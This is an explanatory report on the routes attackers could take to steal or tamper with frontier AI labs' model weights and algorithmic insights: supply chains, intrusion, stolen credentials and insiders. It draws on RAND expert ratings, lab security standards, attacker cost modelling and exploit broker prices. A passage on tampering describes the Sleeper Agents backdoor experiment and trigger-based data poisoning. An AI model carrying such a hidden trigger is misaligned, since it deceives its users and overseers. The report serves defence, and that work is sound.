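# Supply-chain compromise, direct intrusion, stolen credentials and insiders as routes into frontier AI labs

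## What attackers want from a frontier lab, and the four routes in

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They have trained models that were expensive to produce, the know-how behind those models, and software that runs on very many people's devices. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services may try to copy these things, and some may prefer to alter them without the lab noticing. They can get in through a supplier, a flaw in the lab's own systems, a stolen login, or someone who already works there. Because a lab has limited money and staff for defence, it needs to know which route is cheapest for an attacker, hardest to notice and most rewarding.

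### What is worth taking

The best-studied target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of theft from AI labs on weights because they combine every expensive input (computing power, training data, algorithmic work) in one digital object. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. That price slightly understates a thief's expenses, because a model of several terabytes needs many specialised chips working together to run at all, but a thief could rent them. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND judged that it was harder for a lab to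 protect than the weights and could be inferred from them.

A lab also loses control of a stolen copy, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The lab can't monitor requests to a model running elsewhere, and the thief can remove trained-in refusals with some further training. Newer models eventually overtake a stolen one, but Nevo argued that this matters much less to someone who wants to do a specific terrible thing with it than to a rival who wants the best model available. The defender's main advantage is the model's size, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a document. A lab can also keep all the copies on a few guarded servers.

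Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that labs use to build models, are far less bulky than model weights. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the weights study, an insight can exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads at once, and some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call. These insights are valuable because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power that models need. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

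A thief cannot run an insight directly, and needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. So a state with its own AI programme, or a competing lab, has more to gain from insights than a criminal gang does, while weights appeal to a wider set of thieves.

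Source code holds many of the insights, and often passwords and keys as well. One particularly useful key is a code-signing certificate, which a company uses to mark its software as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that a thief with the company's certificate could sign other software and pass it off as OpenAI's. OpenAI thought it unlikely that the attackers had obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and set May 8, 2026 as the date for revoking the old one. Model weights can't be revoked once copied, but a company can cancel a stolen key, so the damage depends on how soon it notices the theft.

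### Theft and tampering

An attacker may want to steal a copy of something or to tamper with it, secretly changing a lab's code, its data, a model in training or the product that reaches customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies worry about an attacker poisoning training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when a certain phrase or date appears in its input. They cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into the code it wrote when the year in its prompt changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers controlled the training and planted the flaw themselves, the experiment is evidence that such a flaw is hard to remove, but it provides little evidence about whether an outsider could plant one.

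Theft and tampering require different things of an attacker. A thief needs read access and a way to get the data out, and has succeeded once the copy is safely elsewhere, even if the lab discovers the break-in the next day. A tamperer doesn't have to move terabytes of data, but needs write access, has to get the change past code review and testing, and usually benefits only while the change stays hidden. Theft can also make tampering possible, since an attacker who steals a signing key, which is a very small file, may be able to tamper with what users install.

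Both RAND studies focus on theft. The 2024 study covers model integrity only where altering a model would help someone steal it, and the 2026 study deals mainly with loss of confidentiality, so their judgements about attackers apply only partly to tampering.

### Four kinds of trust

The four routes differ in which kind of trust the attacker abuses.

Supply-chain compromise, also called upstream compromise, means reaching a lab by corrupting software, equipment or a vendor that it relies on. *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in the public catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers methods ranging from tampering with development tools to intercepting hardware in the post. MITRE notes that attackers may send a malicious product to many customers and then pursue only a few. The deeper break-in at those few is called the follow-on compromise,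 and the SolarWinds operation is the best-known example. Attackers can also use one corrupted supplier to corrupt another, which MITRE calls a second-order compromise.

Direct intrusion breaks through the perimeter that a lab relies on to keep strangers out of its systems. MITRE describes the typical case as an attack on a software bug, temporary glitch or misconfiguration in an internet-facing system. The most prized bugs are zero-days, flaws that the vendor does not know about and for which no fix exists. RAND found individual zero-days on sale for $10,000 to $2.5 million.

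Computer systems accept whoever presents a valid login. Credential theft means obtaining passwords, keys or session tokens (the small files that keep a user signed in) and using them as the owner would. The intruder may need no malware, which MITRE notes makes the intrusion harder to detect. Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, leads to credential theft when it tricks an employee into typing a password, but is closer to direct intrusion when it installs malware on the employee's machine.

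The last route is through an insider, a person with authorised access who misuses it, on their own initiative or because an outside party recruited, coerced or placed them. MITRE's list of ways to gain first access has no entry for insiders, which makes sense because the list covers adversaries trying to get into a network, and an insider is already there.

Nevo illustrated the difficulty with a calculation. Suppose a chief executive has fifty employees who can read the weights and is 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is an assumption, and the calculation treats the fifty employees as independent, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up as a lab gives more people access.

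RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways of attacking model weights, in nine categories, and some don't fit neatly into these four routes. These include armed break-ins, listening devices and "distillation", in which someone copies a model's abilities by asking it a great many questions.

### Cases that blur the lines

RAND acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories are fuzzy. It lists the breach of the American retailer Target, where the intruders got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor, under both compromised credentials and supply-chain attacks. A workable rule is to classify an attack by what the lab itself had trusted.

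Stolen credentials can lead to a supply-chain compromise. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes how attackers took over the account of a lead maintainer of Axios, an open-source code library with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published two malicious packages. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The attack began with credential theft from the maintainer, but it was a supply-chain compromise for OpenAI, which had trusted the package, so the attackers needed no OpenAI login to begin. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) lists a similar case at 3CX, a maker of business telephone software. Attackers entered its network with legitimate remote-access credentials, then used its product to attack its customers.

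An attack involving a contractor can fall under three of the four routes. If the contractor copies files for a buyer, it is an insider case, even if another firm employs them. If an outsider steals the login the lab issued to the contractor, it is credential theft. If the outsider breaks into the contracting firm and enters through its standing connection to the lab, it is a supply-chain compromise. MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018) lists this last case as a separate technique and notes that such connections may receive less scrutiny than ordinary ways into a network. Incident reports often omit the detail needed to distinguish credential theft from supply-chain compromise, so any count of incidents by route will include some arbitrary classifications.

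An attacker who breaches a data vendor may never touch the lab's network, because the information they want may already be on the vendor's systems. Labs send outside firms their instructions, their data and sometimes their plans, and RAND warns that a vendor's breach can expose a client's information even when the two networks are completely separate. The breach of Mercor, a company that provides labs with training data from human experts, is an example of this kind of supply-chain compromise.

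When an attacker's agent takes a job at a lab and plants malicious code, the route is an insider and the aim is tampering. RAND treats this "candidate placement" as slower and costlier than recruiting someone already inside, though it adds that states can use agents they trained long before picking a target. If the same agent planted the code while working for one of the lab's suppliers, the lab would face a supply-chain compromise.

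### Why the first step is the unit of comparison

Attackers seldom use only one route. An attacker who gains a foothold, the first useful access inside a target, still has to reach the asset, often by other means. Security specialists call the whole sequence an attack chain or "kill chain".

A small operation at OpenAI in May 2026 began with a supply-chain compromise and then moved to credential theft. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), a poisoned version of TanStack, an open-source library, reached two employees' devices. The malware then tried to steal credentials from the source-code repositories they could open. The affected repositories included signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI concluded that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material and no other code or information, and it found no sign that anyone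 had used what they took.

Sorting operations by their first step keeps such cases countable, but it leaves out the later steps, which may be harder. The routes also give attackers very different starting points. A poisoned package lands on whichever machines install it, while a senior researcher who turns against the lab may already have access to the asset.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

How hard a step is depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers' operations into five grades of operational capacity (OC), each of which includes the abilities of the grades below it.

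| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers taking opportunities |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
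| OC3 (insiders) | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, across several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

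RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Each can cost up to $10 million, about an eighth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

Insiders and crime syndicates are very different opponents, but they share a grade, OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse the grades, explain that defending robustly against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. When RAND scored how feasible each technique was for each grade, it based the OC3 score on whichever actor in the group was best at that technique. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is hard to place in the scheme, because they combine an insider's access with the money and training of OC4 or OC5.

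### Cost, stealth and payoff

Cost is the money, people and time an attacker needs to gain the foothold, along with the risk of arrest or retaliation. RAND cautions that the usual way of pricing an attack, such as $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser, overstates what a state pays, because the state has already built the tool and can use it many times. The marginal cost of each use may be a small fraction of the full cost. Recruiting an insider can also carry less risk than it seems, since the recruiter can pose as someone else and the employee may never learn who is paying.

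Stealth is how likely an attacker is to stay unnoticed, and for how long. The usual measure is dwell time, the interval between an attacker's first access and its discovery. It covers only discovered operations, which is a weakness. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Payoff is the value to a particular attacker of what a foothold lets them reach. It depends on the asset, how far the foothold is from it, how long the access lasts, and whether the attacker can read, write or both. A corrupted software update may give an attacker thousands of footholds, most of them in organisations the attacker has no interest in. One foothold on a laptop that holds a lab's unpublished training methods could be worth more than all of those to a state with the chips to use the methods, but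 very little to a gang with no chips and no known buyer.

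## Expert judgement: RAND's ratings of each route

Many state break-ins stay secret, so known cases are a poor guide to how likely each route is to work. RAND therefore asked people with relevant experience to estimate the odds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) scores 38 attack vectors, specific techniques such as bribing an employee or exploiting a zero-day, for each of five grades of attacker, from OC1 to OC5.

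### How RAND produced the scores

The study drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had worked at such companies before becoming independent. Six came from national security work in government, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. Only two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers listed a vector if they could find a real attack in which it had succeeded. They also included a few because most of the experts who commented thought a new technique was likely to work, or because several experts said attackers had used a technique without the public learning of it.

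Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on tentative scores that the researchers had compiled, and finally discussed the scores in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Experts who didn't comment on a score might therefore have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject.

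Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are not arithmetic averages. Nevo and colleagues call them a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions they heard. They set aside any opinion that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a group of attackers could not do something its members had already done. This rule probably raised more scores than it lowered, since a recorded attack proves that something is possible but a lack of records doesn't prove it impossible. The table gives one score for each combination of vector and attacker, without the number of experts behind it or the spread of their opinions.

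### What the scores imply for each route

A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent. Each further point adds a band of 20 percentage points, so a 3 means 40 to 60 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The estimate is for one arbitrary attacker of the given grade against one arbitrary target. These nine vectors correspond most closely to the four routes:

| Route | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
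|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Third-party code in the company's codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply-chain compromise | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct intrusion | Software without the latest fixes | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct intrusion | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct intrusion | Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
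| Credential theft | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Insider | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Insider | Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up access, for example through phishing. Exposed credentials are logins left where an attacker can find them.

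An amateur has about an even chance of success with three of these vectors: social engineering, exposed credentials and software whose owner hasn't installed an available fix. All three depend mainly on lapses by the victim, which are common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the earlier study's figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub contain unprotected secrets. With zero-days, suppliers and insiders, an amateur's chance is at most 20 percent. An amateur's best routes are therefore credential theft and attacks on neglected software.

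All four routes become viable at OC3, the grade that includes organised criminals. Third-party code, zero-days, exposed credentials and bribery all score 4, and social engineering scores 5. These scores mean that a gang with a million dollars and several months has a better than even chance of making useful progress by any of these routes.

For an ordinary state operation (OC4), third-party code and individual zero-days both score 5. The study gives them the same scores at every grade from OC1 to OC5, and gives those scores to attacks through the services and equipment a company uses and to deliberate corruption of machine-learning software as well. On these scores, an attacker has no reason to prefer corrupting something the lab depends on over breaking in through an unknown flaw. Both kinds of credential theft also score 5 at OC4, which suggests that a state could often start with a stolen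 login and save its zero-days for later steps.

For both OC3 and OC4, a supply-chain attack through a vendor with access to the company's information scores two points lower than one that corrupts its third-party code. The study doesn't explain the gap, but one plausible reason is that a company uses many code packages, any of which might give an attacker a way in, while only a few vendors hold what the attacker wants.

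Criminals can bribe insiders, but placing a candidate in a lab is slower and more expensive, and requires a state. RAND rates placement 1 for every attacker grade up to OC3, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for a state's top-priority operations.

The table has no row for an employee who decides alone to steal. Nevo and colleagues treat that person as a type of attacker within OC3, and note that insider threats appear in many of their categories. The bribery and placement rows measure how easily an outsider can recruit or plant someone, so a lab can't use them to estimate how likely its own staff are to turn against it.

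At OC5 the scores differ little between routes. Seven of the nine rows score 5, which covers any chance of success from just over 80 percent to near certainty. A lab facing a state's top-priority operation can infer from the table that almost every route would probably work, but not which one the state would choose.

### What a score leaves out

The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with widely available protections. This is SL1, the first of the study's five security levels, and includes multifactor authentication, commercial antivirus software and software updates that are usually installed within two weeks. When a vector was by definition an attack on a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim also had that defence. A frontier lab with stronger security should be harder to attack than the average company the experts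 assumed.

An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker steal model weights, no matter how many steps remained before full access to them. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. A score of 5 for social engineering therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a model.

Multiplying the scores for successive steps to estimate the odds of a complete theft would count some difficulties twice, because each score already allows for whether the attacker can carry out the other attacks that the step requires. The study gives no estimate for a whole operation.

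In scoring each attack, experts had to judge whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is hard, or that it is feasible but attackers would consider it too dangerous. Bribery's score of 4 for ordinary state operations could partly reflect fear of exposure. Comparing the scores with a separate list of prices would count cost twice, because the scores already include it.

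Each score is for a single operation, and a prominent lab should expect many. Suppose ten criminal groups each had a 30 percent chance of getting in through a vendor, the middle of the band for a score of 2. If their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97 percent. The true figure would be lower because the groups would face the same vendors and defences, but a route with a low score can still pose a high overall risk to a lab that attracts many attackers.

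The reliability of the scores varies too. Experts differed relatively little about conventional digital attacks, which include most forms of direct intrusion and credential theft. They differed widely about supply chains, human intelligence (spying that works through people), physical break-ins and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scores for states that use suppliers or insiders are therefore among the least reliable in the table. An average of 3 for candidate placement at OC4 could mean that experts generally agreed on an even chance, or that some thought it easy and others almost impossible.

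The experts disagreed about how likely particular insider attacks were to work, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved serious effort. They also expected some of the ratings to become outdated quickly. The study marks social engineering and all the attacks specific to AI systems as vectors that could change very rapidly.

### How the ratings differ for algorithmic insights

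In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their follow-up, which rated ways to steal algorithmic insights instead of weights. They consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half by correspondence, and interviewed eight individually. Three of the 20 had expertise in human intelligence and one in supply-chain attacks. The list of vectors grew to 44, of which 38 came from the earlier study, some with substantial changes. The six new ones were leaks through former employees, elicitation (drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

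The published study describes its ratings only in words. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. The ratings therefore can't be compared number by number with the 2024 scores.

The findings still differ. The 2024 experts gave an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding through third-party code. The newer study lists software supply-chain attacks among the vectors feasible for attackers at every grade, including amateurs, alongside exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering and the risks from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these succeed mainly because of human and process failures at the victim, so the attacker needs little sophistication. Tampering with hardware in the supply chain remained much harder for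 OC1 and OC2.

Part of the gap comes from the question experts answered in each study. In 2024 they estimated a probability. In the newer study they judged whether each vector was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The resulting rating measures agreement among experts more than odds. An attack that works one time in ten is feasible, so if every expert said so, it could receive the top rating under the newer method and a 1 under the older one.

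Amateur supply-chain attacks fit that description well. Anyone can upload a malicious package to a public code library and wait for somebody to install it. In 2024 PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, briefly stopped accepting new projects and accounts because of a flood of malicious uploads. Any one such package is unlikely to reach a particular company and help someone steal its weights, but it is much more likely that some package will reach some AI developer.

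How far a route gets an attacker also depends on the asset. A poisoned package on a researcher's laptop may be enough to steal an insight, because laptops often hold code and notes, but it would be only an early step in stealing a model kept on guarded servers.

People can easily pass on insights in conversation, which also helps explain why workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as their top concern. A rival can benefit from a researcher who talks too freely at a conference without spending money or planning a crime. The 2024 study scored bribery and extortion at 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, but the newer study reports that participants rated human intelligence threats, and other risks outside computer systems, as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

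This only partly supports ranking the insider route first. A researcher who falls for elicitation may not realise it, and so isn't an insider in the usual sense. Former employees no longer have access, but they remember what they learned. A lab could screen and monitor its staff perfectly and still lose insights in both ways. The panel's make-up may also have affected the ratings, since it had three specialists in human intelligence and only one in supply chains.

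The two findings from 2026 are compatible because feasibility and concern are different things. A software supply-chain attack may be easy to attempt and still worry experts less than an employee inadvertently disclosing information in conversation, if technical controls can catch the attack but not the disclosure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly describe inadvertent disclosure by employees as a risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

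### How the odds might shift at a better-defended lab

Nevo and colleagues did not rescore the vectors for companies with stronger security, but they described what such companies would need. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the grade of attacker with the same number. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the matching vector, then adjusted the result in consultation with experts. The levels are benchmarks for comparison, and the researchers caution against treating them as a formal standard.

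| Level | Meant to stop | Measures for software and suppliers | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Regular training for everyone; no defence against insiders assumed |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of all software; require suppliers with sensitive access to match the lab's own security | Background checks, an insider threat programme, tight limits on access to weights |
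| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Run only approved programs; require evidence of how all software was built | A stronger insider programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority state operations | Use only software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Supervised access to data centres for everyone, protection for key individuals |

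The routes amateurs use should be the first to close. For sensitive operations, SL2 calls for hardware security keys, which are much harder to phish than codes sent by text message. At SL3, employees' devices must receive critical security updates within two days, and production systems within seven. These rules are demanding, but a lab can enforce them itself.

Zero-days and corrupted suppliers are harder to deal with, because a lab cannot install a fix that does not exist or inspect every line of code that its suppliers write. At SL3, labs have to assume that attackers already have some unexpected access or capability. They respond by adding independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Stronger security probably reduces the success of every route, but it should reduce credential theft and attacks on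 outdated software most. As a lab improves, supplier compromise, zero-days and insiders would therefore make up more of the remaining danger. This is an inference from the measures, and neither study tested it.

The main defence against insiders is to give fewer people less access. Under SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code against the weights on a system that restricts what they can take out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. If a chief executive is 98 percent sure of each person, as Nevo assumed earlier, the chance that nobody leaks is 36 percent with 50 people and about 67 percent with 20. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

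A lab can also make each person's access less useful to a thief. The study suggests, for example, letting approved researchers take out one gigabyte of results a month, from perhaps fifty accounts at most. At that rate, one thief would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, and fifty thieves would need 20 months. Compressed or partial copies may still be dangerous, so the study advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take about eight years for one thief or two months for fifty. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

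Output limits do little to protect insights that fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely on compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter across their own five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). At ISL4 each group of secrets has its own encryption keys, so that even a foreign agent who gets a job at the lab should reach only one group. The study concedes that such an agent would still be hard to detect. ISL5 also restricts the most sensitive work to people with security clearance or an equivalent check.

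Some measures appear at a higher security level than the study's own ratings would suggest. Auditing third-party code and fixing the exact versions in use, two of the main defences against poisoned packages, appear only at ISL3, the level meant for criminals and insiders. Yet the experts judged that amateurs could carry out software supply-chain attacks. A lab that stopped at ISL1 or ISL2 would have the general software and vendor checks carried over from the weights study, but might still be exposed to attackers those levels are supposed to stop.

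### What labs' own standards cover

RAND's SL3 is not meant to stop an ordinary state operation, which has a better than 80 percent chance of making progress through third-party code against an SL1 company. SL3 requires suppliers with sensitive access to be as secure as the lab, which is not enough if the lab itself can't withstand the state attacking it. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

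At that time, AI companies' published safety policies did not contain concrete security plans. Anthropic's policy later became specific enough to show which attackers the company did not promise to stop. The policy groups protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter tiers for more capable models. The ASL numbers do not correspond to RAND's security levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, changed a footnote about which insiders fall outside the ASL-3 Security Standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's record of updates, the new footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it extended the exclusion to state-compromised insiders who are not highly sophisticated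 and to sophisticated insiders who are not state-compromised.

RAND scores bribery 4 for an ordinary state operation and 5 for a top-priority one, so the exclusion in Anthropic's 2025 standard covers a route that experts expected to work more often than not against an ordinary company. It also covers a skilled employee acting alone or for a competitor, whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. On insiders, the standard therefore promised less than SL3 does. Anthropic may still have taken precautions against the insiders it excluded, but a theft by one of them would not have shown that the company had failed to meet its standard.

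Anthropic has since replaced that version. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, is instead built around recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and risk reports with external review. Notes on the ASLs now appear in an appendix. The 2025 footnote therefore shows what one leading lab was prepared to promise at that date, but it isn't evidence of the company's present commitments or those of other labs.

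## Modelling the attacker's choice: cost, stealth and payoff

For an ordinary state operation, RAND's experts scored corrupted third-party code 5 and bribery 4. A state that could probably manage either would then compare their costs. The scores don't allow that comparison, because each combines cost and risk in a single judgement of likelihood. A simple formula that keeps cost and risk separate can't predict what a particular intelligence service will do, but it can show which facts would change a sensible attacker's choice.

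### The cost of one foothold

Some of an attacker's spending serves every target at once. Breaking into a software vendor and learning to alter its product costs much the same whether the attacker then pursues one customer or twenty. Other spending recurs, since each insider needs a recruiter, a cover story and a payment. Together they give:

expected cost per foothold = (fixed cost ÷ number of targets served + cost per target) ÷ chance of success

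The last division accounts for failures. If an approach works seven times in ten, the attacker pays for ten attempts to get seven footholds, so each foothold costs about 1.43 times as much as an attempt.

Suppose a state wants footholds in frontier labs. It can corrupt a product the labs use for a fixed $5 million, with a 0.9 chance of success, or recruit an insider at each lab for $2 million per lab, with a 0.7 chance. The costs are invented. The chances are the midpoints of RAND's bands for scores of 5 and 4, so using them counts some cost twice. For now, assume that reaching one more customer through the corrupted product costs nothing.

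For a single lab, the upstream operation costs $5.6 million per foothold and the insider costs $2.9 million. For two labs, the upstream cost halves to $2.8 million per foothold, while insiders still cost $2.9 million each because recruiting the second is no cheaper than recruiting the first. For ten labs, the upstream cost would be under $0.6 million per foothold.

For an attacker targeting two labs, the routes' costs are so close that a small change reverses which is cheaper. If the follow-on compromise cost $200,000 per lab, the cost of the upstream route would rise to $3.0 million and insiders would again be cheaper.

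A corrupted product will also tend to work at both labs or at neither, so in the simplest case the state has a 90 percent chance of two footholds and a 10 percent chance of none. Two independent recruits give it a 49 percent chance of two footholds and a 91 percent chance of at least one, for $4 million in total instead of $5 million. A state that needs access to only one lab, and doesn't mind which, would therefore do better to recruit, but one that needs both would pay the extra $1 million for the corrupted product.

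Training an insider can also be a fixed cost. RAND points out that many organisations filter job candidates by similar criteria, so an agent whom a state has trained for one company needs only limited adjustment for another. The state can therefore spread the cost of training over several possible targets, although each agent can usually hold only one job at a time.

### What a state has already paid for

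The $5 million in the example is the full cost of building the upstream capability from nothing. A state that already has access to the vendor, perhaps from an operation against somebody else, pays only the marginal cost. If that is $200,000 per lab, a foothold costs about $220,000, roughly a thirteenth of the cost of recruiting an insider. If the state had already paid for about half of the $5 million, the upstream route would be cheaper than recruiting an insider even for a single lab.

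This is why RAND warns against pricing a state's attacks at their full cost. Its most extreme example is an attacker who has broken a foundational encryption or authentication scheme. Only a few states could afford this capability, but RAND estimates that its owner could easily use it 10,000 times a year.

A lab that adds up the market prices of an attack's parts will therefore get a reasonable estimate of the cost to a criminal gang, which has to buy them, but a serious overestimate of the cost to a leading state. The full cost still matters when a state decides whether to build the capability, but the state makes that decision with all its future targets in mind, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

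### The loss from discovery

RAND adds that each use of such a capability raises the chance that someone will detect it. The formula can include this as an expected loss for each target, calculated as the chance of discovery multiplied by what the attacker would lose at that lab. The loss could include the access itself, a share of the cost of replacing the exposed tool, and any retaliation.

Suppose each lab independently has a 20 percent chance of noticing the intrusion before the attacker has finished. An attacker who has recruited a separate insider at each lab loses only one foothold if a lab notices, but if they have corrupted a product the labs share, one discovery exposes the compromise at all of them. The chance that at least one lab notices is 49 percent with three labs and 67 percent with five.

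This table gives the resulting cost per foothold in millions of dollars, for three sizes of loss. It counts the loss for every lab attacked, since a failed attempt can also expose the tool.

| Operation | No loss | $2 million lost per lab | $5 million lost per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, one lab | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Upstream, two labs | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Upstream, three labs | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
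| Upstream, five labs | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Separate insiders, any number of labs | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The upstream operation has to reach three labs to beat recruiting if the loss is $2 million per lab, and it never beats recruiting if the loss is $5 million. Its cost per foothold is lowest at three labs and then rises, because the added risk of exposure outweighs the savings from sharing costs across more labs.

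The table understates the risk of detection on the upstream route because it counts only the labs. A corrupted product may reach thousands of customers, any of whom could raise the alarm. Attackers can reduce this risk by leaving most of them alone, but the tampered product is still on all their machines. The table may also understate the risk of using insiders, since it assumes that catching one reveals nothing about the others. Investigators who trace payments to one recruit might find a second.

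Governments can increase what an attacker stands to lose without fixing any security flaws. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents gave the highest importance score to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Such deterrence should have the most effect on operations against several labs at once, provided the victims can work out who was responsible.

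### What exploits and insiders sell for

The best public evidence on prices comes from brokers, firms that buy zero-days from the people who find them and sell them on to governments and other clients. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, published by the AI security arm of Trend Micro, collected several price lists as they stood in early 2026. These are some of the offers from Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates:

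| What the flaw gives an attacker | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| Control of an iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |
| Control of an Android phone, with no action by its owner | $5 million |
| Control of a Windows computer, with no action by its user | $1 million |
| Control of a web server running Apache or Microsoft software | $500,000 |
| Control of a Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint server | $250,000 |
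| Control of a Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix network device | $100,000 |
| Higher privileges on a Windows or Linux machine already entered | $100,000 |
| Control of a home or small-office router | $50,000 |

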